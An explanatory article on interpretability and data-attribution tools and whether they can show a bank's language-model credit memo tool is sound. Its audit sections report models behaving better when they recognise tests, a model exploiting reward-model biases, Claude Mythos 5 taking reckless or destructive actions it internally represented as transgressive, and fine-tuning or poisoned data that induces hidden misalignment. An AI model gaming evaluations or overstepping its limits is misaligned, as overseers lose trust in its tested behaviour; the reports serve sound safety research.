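Two leading research teams have recently narrowed their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to more practical problems. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how networks work, but now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's text and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One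 of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. For an activation $a$, it usually computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top a + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. To find out whether a memo model registers that an applicant does seasonal work, a validator could record its activations on 500 files from seasonal workers and 500 from other applicants. The validator would train the probe on most of the files and test it on the rest.

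If the probe does well on the test files, the validator can claim that the activations at that layer contain the information in a simple form. The claim would fail if accuracy dropped to chance on files with different wording, because the probe might only have learned to recognise a word such as "harvest". Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The activations may encode that an applicant picks fruit for a living without this affecting the memo.

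A probe also detects only what its maker chose to look for. *LatentQA* notes that probes usually output a single number or token, which limits the behaviours they can capture. Some newer tools don't require that choice in advance. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from 2026, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each later number in the model changes when an earlier one changes slightly, and averages them over many positions in many texts.

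Some of those positions are very noisy. In the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The new lens identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They describe the work as preliminary. A reading from the lens, like one from a probe, doesn't show that the concept affected the output.

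### Autoencoders that write text and autoencoders that list features

An autoencoder converts an activation into another form and then rebuilds the activation from that form. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the intermediate form must have kept most of the information.

In the newest kind, the intermediate form is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction. The measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained,

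$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar a\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat a$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar a$ the average one. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score is evidence that the text as a whole carries much of the information in the activation, but not that each sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations include false details, though usually on the right theme. For example, when the input mentions a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king who doesn't appear in it. A reader can refute such a detail by checking the input, but can't refute a claim about what the model is inferring this way. Claims that recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so a validator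 should give little weight to a single mention of "likely to default".

In the older kind, the sparse autoencoder, the intermediate form is a long list of features, few of them active at once. A basic version computes

$$f_k = \max(0,\; u_k^\top a + b_k), \qquad \hat a = c + \sum_k f_k d_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ and $d_k$ is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. Training minimises $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k f_k$. The first term penalises poor copies and the second penalises having many active features. The researcher then reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and gives it a label, such as "gaps in employment".

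The label is a claim about when the feature is active, and the texts that activate it most strongly are a poor test of that claim on their own. A validator could refute the label by sampling texts that activate the feature moderately and finding that most have nothing to do with employment. Finding that the feature stays inactive on many files that describe employment gaps would also count against the label.

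The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When they fitted autoencoders with about 131,000 features each to one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Some autoencoder designs were more stable than others. So if one sparse autoencoder has no feature for seasonal work, this is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

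Sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing in comparisons with simple methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes built on sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary probes and other standard classifiers on 113 datasets, including under hard conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. The autoencoder probes sometimes did best on a single dataset, but adding them to the standard methods did not consistently improve results. A validator who already knows what to look for should therefore start with an ordinary probe. The case for using an autoencoder is that it can find things the validator didn't think to look for.

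Researchers are still developing sparse autoencoders. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a version that works on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. This version might suit properties that aren't located in any single word, such as the grudging tone of a memo.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the internal features that led to one output, not the training data behind it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines it as a set of nodes and weighted arrows. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each layer and position, and the candidates for the next token. Each arrow's weight is the estimated contribution of one node to another.

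Until recently, researchers interpreted these graphs by hand, reading example texts for each feature and deciding what it stood for. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. It describes each feature by the inputs that affect it and the outputs it affects, groups features with similar roles, and has a language model write an explanation for each group. It then scores each explanation by using it to simulate the group's behaviour. On tasks that people had already analysed, the system recovered interpretable circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it also found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice it would normally refuse. The main benefit for a validator is that someone else could rerun the labelling, which is harder when the labels depend on one researcher's reading.

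The arrows are difficult to compute in the original model. A language model contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs with features that people can label. The result is a replacement model. For any one prompt, they add error nodes to make up the difference between the two models and hold the attention patterns fixed. Each arrow from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ then has the weight

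$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Adding up all the arrows into a feature gives its total input. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the software removes the ones that matter least to the output.

#### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

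The researchers first computed the graph and read example texts for the features in it. They then grouped features with related meanings and named the groups, using names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The last two groups make particular next words more likely.

The arrows between the groups showed that "Dallas" activated "Texas" and "capital" activated "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then contributed to "say Austin", which raised the probability of the right answer. The graph also had arrows directly from "Dallas" features to the answer, which showed a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

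These findings described the replacement model. To test them on Claude itself, the researchers suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

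In the last test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

The two-step account would have failed if the swap had left the answer at "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust the account to fit the results. But some of the agreement was guaranteed, because their technique holds the early layers at the altered values, so direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

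#### How often the graphs work

By their own judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A validator who used the graphs to examine one disputed memo would probably not get a useful answer.

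Ameisen and colleagues tested the method in more detail, mostly on a small model with 18 layers. Their best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was demanding because it used only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features still had a reconstruction error of about 22%.

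Error nodes let the graph for a single prompt match the original model's output exactly, but nobody can interpret them. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt through features alone. With an older design that fitted a separate transcoder to each layer, the figure for the same prompt was 37%. Removing nine-tenths of a graph's nodes to make it easier for people to read also typically reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%.

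The graphs predict the effects of changes to the original model moderately well. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features, the predicted and actual effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

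The original graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. If a memo model used an applicant's postcode when writing "unreliable", the graph wouldn't explain why the model attended to the postcode. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an account of attention patterns to the graphs.

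### Changing the model and watching the output

The Dallas experiment relied on interventions, which are the main way to test what the other tools suggest. A researcher can switch a component off, replace its value with one from another prompt, or steer the model by adding a chosen direction $v$ to an activation:

$$a' = a + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output changes, the researcher can claim that the component affects this output under this kind of change. The claim would be in trouble if random changes of the same size had the same effect, because then the model might simply be reacting to damage.

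A correct label doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one of their text explanations to change the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", turned the edit into a steering direction, and applied it to Claude Opus 4.6. The steering worked about half the time. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour.

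*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for calling an explanation faithful. Its scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance. The model must also have been trained to handle the altered states those interventions produce. The Dallas test arguably fails the second condition because the researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which these features never take in normal use. This may have put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach. Swapping in values from a real prompt is closer to normal operation.

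#### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of model components that produces a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by disrupting the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour remains. The public benchmark MIB applies this test to 12 combinations of task and model, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced the method that led MIB's circuit leaderboard in September 2026.

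The benchmark keeps between 0.1% and 100% of the model's components intact, measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer at each share, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. The leading method averaged 5.6, so its circuits typically preferred the right answer several times more strongly than the full model did. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote an answer, but a validator who wants an accurate description of the model has reason to be wary of them, because they leave out whatever was suppressing the answer.

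A circuit that passes such a test may not be the only explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate circuit. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a large language model, so the number of alternative circuits is unknown. Two validators could study the same memo and find different circuits that both pass the standard tests.

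Large models also run several mechanisms at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated. In one case, they studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient in a soup. The graph showed only a weak route through the features for these biases and stronger routes through general cooking features, yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

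The graph for a credit memo could have the same structure. A feature that responds to the applicant's postcode could have only a thin arrow to the word "unreliable" and still determine whether the model writes it. A validator who read the graph without testing the weaker routes could miss the postcode's influence.

### Audits before release

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of using these tools before releasing a model. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests, and Anthropic's first to include such an account was the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025).

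Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Disturbing a model can itself make it behave worse, so this result is only convincing if subtracting random directions of the same size has much less effect.

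When a bank tests a memo model on invented applicants, the model may treat them more fairly than real ones if their files look artificial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that Sonnet 5's activations appear largely to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model recognized it was being tested without saying so. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that such signs appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 tests, and that in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The method also gave a positive reading 4% of the time in ordinary use, so results just above 5% are weak evidence. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered the readings,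 as expected if the method detects when the model recognizes a test.

The same audit investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the autoencoder's explanations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. This led them to search the training data, where they found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left untranslated. A mechanistic tool helped find faulty training data without attribution scores, and the researchers could confirm the fault by reading the examples.

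Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) covers a larger monitoring effort. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, an automated system sampled transcripts during training and used sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high grade without doing the task properly). *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary in the set, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its activations indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. An auditor who saw only the transcripts might have thought that the model had misunderstood the rules.

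Finding a problem this way is much more informative than finding none. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method had a "very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that mattered for safety, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. The tools have improved since, but a bank still can't take a clean result as proof that its memo model ignores postcodes.

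### Attributing an internal concept to training data

Mechanistic tools can show that a model represents seasonal work as a sign of unreliability, but they don't show which training data taught it to. Ordinary influence functions address the data but usually start from the exact words of one output, so they can favour texts with similar wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combined the two approaches in February 2026. They take a direction $v$ from a probe or a sparse autoencoder and measure how strongly the concept is present as $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$. Then they put $f_v$ where an influence function normally has the loss on the output:

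$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta).$$

The score estimates how much training on example $z$ affects the presence of the concept when the model processes the text $x$.

The researchers tested Concept Influence by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or wrong solutions to maths problems. As with the risky financial advice in Rosser and Lee's test, the harm can spread to unrelated subjects, where the model becomes malicious or sycophantic. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model grade its behaviour. Concept Influence beat the ordinary influence function on all four datasets.

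However, scoring 1,000 examples this way took 1,170 seconds, about as long as the 1,161 seconds for the ordinary method. Neither figure includes the time needed to compute the curvature. Kowal and colleagues therefore also tried a much simpler score, $v^\top a(z)$, which they call a vector filter. It measures how strongly the concept is present in the training example itself, and it took 57 seconds.

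On real data, the simple filter did best. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on a public collection of conversations in which people wrote both the questions and the assistant's answers. About 2–3% of the examples were toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but it also raised its score for malicious behaviour from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and a malice score of 0.8. The filter sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset, where nothing in a wrong solution resembles malice.

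The vector filter finds examples that contain the concept. This is closer to a search by meaning than to attribution, because the filter doesn't estimate how the model would behave if it hadn't been trained on those examples. For either method, a validator needs a direction that represents the intended concept. If a probe for "unreliable" has learned to detect rural postcodes instead, the scores will identify the memos the model learned about rural postcodes from.

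### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025) introduced representation gradient tracing, another method that works with activations. It computes how the activation at one layer should change to make an answer more likely. The resulting gradient has only a few thousand numbers, rather than the billions in a gradient over the model's parameters.

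The method gives each example a two-part signature. The first part is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the question. The second is the gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how the activation would have to change to produce that answer. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the output under investigation.

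Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on ordinary instructions mixed with planted bad examples. In one test, 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful. On every model, at least 98% of the top 100 results from their new attribution method were planted examples, compared with 43–56% for the best competing method, which uses parameter gradients. In another test, a trigger word in the prompt switched on unwanted behaviour. The new method found the planted examples almost perfectly, while the other methods' top 100 results contained hardly more of them than the 5% expected by chance. When the planted examples were factual errors, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver, they made up 88–98% of the new method's top 100.

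It also needed far less computing. On Llama 2 7B it took 22 minutes, while an ordinary influence function took 20 hours. The influence function ran out of memory on the 70-billion-parameter version, but this method still worked there, and 98.5% of its top 100 results were planted.

These are retrieval tests, so they don't show that deleting the top results would remove the behaviour. The planted examples were also distinctive as a group, whereas a bank's old memos might express the same prejudice in many different ways.

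The signature is a poor fit for credit memos too, because it uses only the first token of the answer. That works when a model has to choose at once between refusing and complying, but a memo may begin "The applicant" whatever its verdict, and the word "unreliable" may come eighty words later. Li and colleagues also describe a version that scores individual words across the whole answer. In the single example they give, it highlighted the wrong chemical symbol in the training text, and they don't report accuracy figures for this version.

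## Whether the tools can show that a design is sound

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies cover conceptual soundness in three sentences of SR 26-2. A validator has to assess and document the model's design, construction, assumptions, data selection and developmental testing, as well as the developers' qualitative judgments. The agencies accept that checking a model's theory may be less practical for some models than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They also expect a critical look at the quality and amount of the developmental evidence. The guidance excludes generative AI, so a US bank that applies this passage to a language model does so by choice.

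The concession covers only theory. A scorecard rests on the simple theory that people with steady incomes find it easier to repay, so a steady income should earn points. A validator can check that each fact about a borrower moves the score in a sensible direction. No comparable theory explains why a model trained to predict the next word should be able to judge a borrower, so a bank could offer interpretability measures or a benchmark instead. It would still have to document its choices, data and tests.

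The agencies don't define "interpretability measures". Mechanistic tools fit the phrase's ordinary meaning. Attribution fits less well, but a bank could present it as evidence about data selection, which the agencies want anyway.

Soundness also depends on the use. The same weights could be a sound basis for summarising complaints but not for grading borrowers. The agencies suggest that a bank consider additional analysis when it extends a model beyond its original application. Using a general language model on loan files is always such an extension, because the developer trained it to handle all kinds of text.

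For the credit memo tool, the passage breaks down into these questions:

| Question for the validator | What attribution adds | What mechanistic tools add | What neither adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a language model, and why this one? | Nothing | Nothing | The purpose, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them |
| What does the design assume, for example that postcodes don't affect the memo? | Candidates for the text that taught a bad association | A test of whether an internal feature changes the memo | Whether the association holds among real borrowers |
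| Who decided what a good memo looks like? | A list of influential memos to reread | Traits that separate preferred drafts from rejected ones | Whether those people judged well |
| Why these training data? | A ranking of the fine-tuning data for review | Hypotheses about what the data teach | Whether the data represent the bank's applicants |
| Did the developers build what they specified? | Little | Little | Code review, version records and replication |
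| Did the tests cover the intended use? | Ideas for test cases | Signs that the model recognises a test | Results on representative files |

### The case for the tools

A supporter of these tools could argue as follows:

1. To call a design sound, a validator has to know why the model works.
2. Attribution and mechanistic tools show why it works.
3. So these tools can establish that the design is sound.

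One very good example supports the second premise. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied two stages in the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute. After learning from example answers, the model refused harmful requests, such as one for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The institute then trained it on about 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards the model complied with such requests far more often, but only when they included a formatting instruction, such as a fifty-word limit.

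Goodfire's researchers took 150 such requests, measured how the activations for complying answers differed from those for refusals, and averaged the differences into a single direction. They then looked for training pairs whose two answers differed in that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so the labels were apparently reversed.

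Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 63% on a separate set of 120 requests. Swapping the labels on the top pairs cut harmful answers by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the data from the worst four cut harmful answers by 84%. A validator would want this kind of evidence about data selection, because it identifies a faulty source and confirms the fault by retraining. Running the probe on the full dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that graded every pair.

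But even an obvious explanation can fail such a test. Rosser and Lee, whose attempts to filter out broad behaviours mostly failed, also removed every bold marker from the fine-tuning documents, and the retrained model used bold in just as many answers. A validator who had blamed the bold text in those documents would have been wrong. The second premise holds for only some behaviours, and nobody can tell whether it holds for a given behaviour without retraining or an intervention.

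### Why a model gives an answer and why the answer is right

Even if the tools worked perfectly, it wouldn't follow that they can show a design is sound, because the argument uses "why the model works" in two senses. It can mean why the model produces a particular output, which is a fact about the model, or why that output tends to be correct, which also depends on the world. Attribution and mechanistic tools address only the first, but someone validating a design's soundness needs both.

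Rajan, Seru and Vig tested a subprime mortgage model with a formula so simple that a validator could see exactly how it reached each prediction. The validator could also have refitted the model without any chosen loan to measure that loan's effect. Even this perfect mechanistic evidence and perfect attribution would not have helped the validator foresee the model's later errors, because its early success had depended on lenders' habits, which then changed.

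The tools are better at showing that a design is unsound than that it is sound. If suppressing the features that respond to postcodes changes the memo's verdict, and random changes don't, the design violates the bank's own assumption. The validator can establish this without a theory about borrowers. Finding no such effect is only modest evidence that the design is sound, as in the audits before release.

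### One output and a whole use

A lender approves a model for a use, such as drafting memos for every consumer loan application, so an explanation of one memo may prove very little. A validator can instead explain a random sample of memos. If none of 300 sampled memos depends on the applicant's postcode, the validator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all memos do. At 50,000 applications a year, up to about 500 applicants could still be affected.

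In practice the sample wouldn't be random either. At the one-in-four success rate that Lindsey and colleagues had with attribution graphs, a validator would have to try 1,200 memos to explain 300, and the other 900 might be the strange cases that most need explaining.

A better reply is to test one factor across all the files instead of fully explaining each one. A validator who has the model's weights can suppress a direction on 10,000 files and count how many verdicts change. Goodfire's direction similarly came from 150 requests and led to a change in the training data that reduced the behaviour on other requests. Such a test answers the objection, but only for factors the validator can name. It also doesn't cover how people use the model, such as whether officers read the file before the memo.

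### Benchmarking without an explanation

The agencies mention benchmarking as an alternative to interpretability measures, which weakens the first premise. Benchmarking here means comparing a model with another that does the same job, not testing it on a public AI exam. A bank could score the same past applicants with its language model and its existing scorecard. If the language model predicted default better, the bank could argue that no explanation is needed. People rely on many things they can't explain, and a simple comparison is easier to check than an attribution graph.

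Comparing rival models is not enough, because the comparison covers only the files in the test and the models can share a fault. If one branch's officers were unusually strict, every model that learned from the bank's files might use the branch name as a sign of risk, and all of them would fail when the branch got new staff. The bank would also need people to grade memos, and they might share the prejudice it is looking for.

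A validator can also catch the branch-name problem without looking inside the model, by changing only the branch name in each file and seeing whether the memo changes. This works even on a rented model. Mechanistic tools add most when the validator can't make such an edit cleanly, for example because the model infers an applicant's nationality from many small details. So the first premise is too strong. A benchmark and a good set of edited files could justify a design for a low-stakes use without any account of the model's internals, but for lending they leave doubts that internal evidence could reduce.

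### What practitioners accept as soundness

Banks disagree about whether it is worth trying to validate generative models. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), an opinion piece from the trade publication Risk.net, quotes the head of AI at a large global bank as saying, "You cannot validate a foundation model." (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt.) Most banks avoided validating assistants such as Microsoft Copilot by classifying them as productivity tools rather than models. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, by contrast, validated generative models by default even before SR 26-2. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, concedes that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense but still wants formal validation before use, partly to expose their weaknesses. Sharma doesn't expect validation to be exhaustive, and calls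 human review the most important control against invented facts.

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of what such a validation could contain. Seven Wells Fargo employees wrote it in a personal capacity. They divide conceptual soundness into six reviews, and one of the uses they consider is a chatbot that retrieves and summarises outside research for credit memos.

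Bhattacharyya and colleagues begin with a review of the published literature on the foundation model, which partly makes up for how little developers disclose. The validator then reviews the data the bank controls, checking that test samples represent the population, that the example summaries used for fine-tuning are good and consistent, and that no card or social security numbers are included. The foundation model's own data are inaccessible, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test their integrity. Next, the validator reviews the specification, asking the developers to justify their prompts, fine-tuning settings and the settings that control how the model picks words.

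Bhattacharyya and colleagues find the usual explainability methods inadequate. SHAP and LIME score how much each part of an input contributed to an output, but they require a lot of computation and treat the text as separate words. The researchers would prefer to trace each fact in the output to its source in the input. They consider the model's overall behaviour much harder to explain, and suggest that sets of behavioural tests might help.

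For fairness, they propose running other models over the output to detect bias, since nobody can clean the foundation model's data. The benchmarking review covers whether a simpler method would do, such as copying a document's key sentences instead of writing a summary.

None of the six reviews calls for training-data attribution or for examining the model's activations. That is reasonable for a summary, because a reader can compare each sentence with the document, but less reasonable for a judgment such as "unreliable". If the file states that the applicant works from May to October, the validator can trace that fact to its source, but the inference from seasonal work to unreliability has no source in the file.

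Breeden (2025), who runs an analytics company and heads an association of model risk managers, takes a similar position in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*. Breeden recommends that banks document their fine-tuning data, prompts and later adjustments rather than try to audit a foundation model, and that they prioritize monitoring over pre-use validation.

*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* (Maheshwari, 2026) describes a completed case in which a large language model helped reduce the number of alerts from sanctions screening. In this screening, banks compare the names of customers and payees with official lists of sanctioned people and companies. The software flags near matches, but most are false alarms that staff have to clear one by one. Maheshwari applied the principles of SR 11-7 and reports that the system improved precision and was easier to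 audit.

Maheshwari used three measures as evidence that the model's reasoning was reliable. They were prompt variance (roughly, how much the answers change when the prompt changes), stability (roughly, how consistent the answers are) and human alignment (roughly, how well the answers agree with human judgment). Maheshwari rightly presents these as proxies, because a model can do well on all three for a bad reason. For example, if analysts had always cleared alerts about one country too quickly, a model that copied them would be stable and would agree with them closely.

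Human agreement with a model is better evidence in sanctions screening than in lending. A sanctions alert has a right answer, because the customer either is or isn't the person on the list, and an analyst can often settle it with a date of birth. Whether a seasonal worker is "unreliable" has no right answer yet when a loan officer reads the memo, and an officer who agrees with the model may have written some of the memos it was trained on.

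In these cases practitioners mostly accept evidence about the model's behaviour, along with documentation of the parts they control, as evidence of soundness. SR 26-2 can be read to allow this. But a bank may then reuse the same test results for outcomes analysis and report two checks when it has done only one. Checking conceptual soundness separately from outcomes is useful partly because a model can pass one check and fail the other.

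### Whether reading the data shows what a model will learn

When regulators ask about data selection, they assume that a reviewer can tell roughly from the training data what the model will learn. This is close to true for a scorecard. If seasonal workers in the records repaid less often than otherwise similar borrowers, the scorecard will give them fewer points, and the validator can calculate how many fewer.

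Language models can learn things that their data don't appear to contain. For example, a model fine-tuned on narrow data can become harmful on unrelated subjects. This was first found with deliberately insecure code, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding. A reviewer who read the insecure code might have expected the model to write bad code, but probably not to become malicious. Even harmless text can have such effects. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which He and others chose 100 harmless fine-tuning examples by their gradients. Training on those examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were unusually common among the chosen examples.

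Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested the assumption using language models as the reviewers. They fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each. The reviewer had to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased gets a higher risk estimate than one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading models that read 100 examples from the dataset scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

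A more structured method scored 0.80. A language model inspected the dataset with search tools and wrote a report on its harmful patterns. Further readings of that report produced ratings of how coherently and broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple regression combined these ratings with how often that misbehaviour had appeared after other fine-tuning runs and how prone the model was to it beforehand.

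On a test set split evenly between the two outcomes, this method was right about 70% of the time. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the original test cases. If the method is equally accurate for both outcomes, a forecast of "no problem" lowers the estimated risk from 22% to about 11%. That would help a bank decide what to test, but it is too weak to justify approving a dataset. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in conversation. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples their method flagged, the models usually chose fewer bad answers, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

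Data can also be written to deceive a reviewer. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Banks face a more ordinary risk when they use one language model to write training examples for another. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* traces two odd behaviours, blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about dates, largely to the model that wrote the training examples. A bank that asks a large model to write sample memos could pass on that model's habits in the same way, even if every memo reads well.

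Attribution can sometimes find a connection that a reader would miss. Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers from models that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of the insecure examples and of 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The text of the code had nothing in common with the harmful answers. Yet 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% of the time for a Mistral model, a random insecure example's gradient resembled those of the harmful answers more than a random secure example's did. The comparison requires harmful answers, so a bank could use this test only after its model had produced them.

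They also applied the method before training. From Tulu 3, a public set of about 939,000 fine-tuning examples, they removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%, a better result than having a language model judge the examples. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems, which nobody screening for harmful content would have flagged. Reading the documents worked better in Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice, probably because the harm there was visible in the text.

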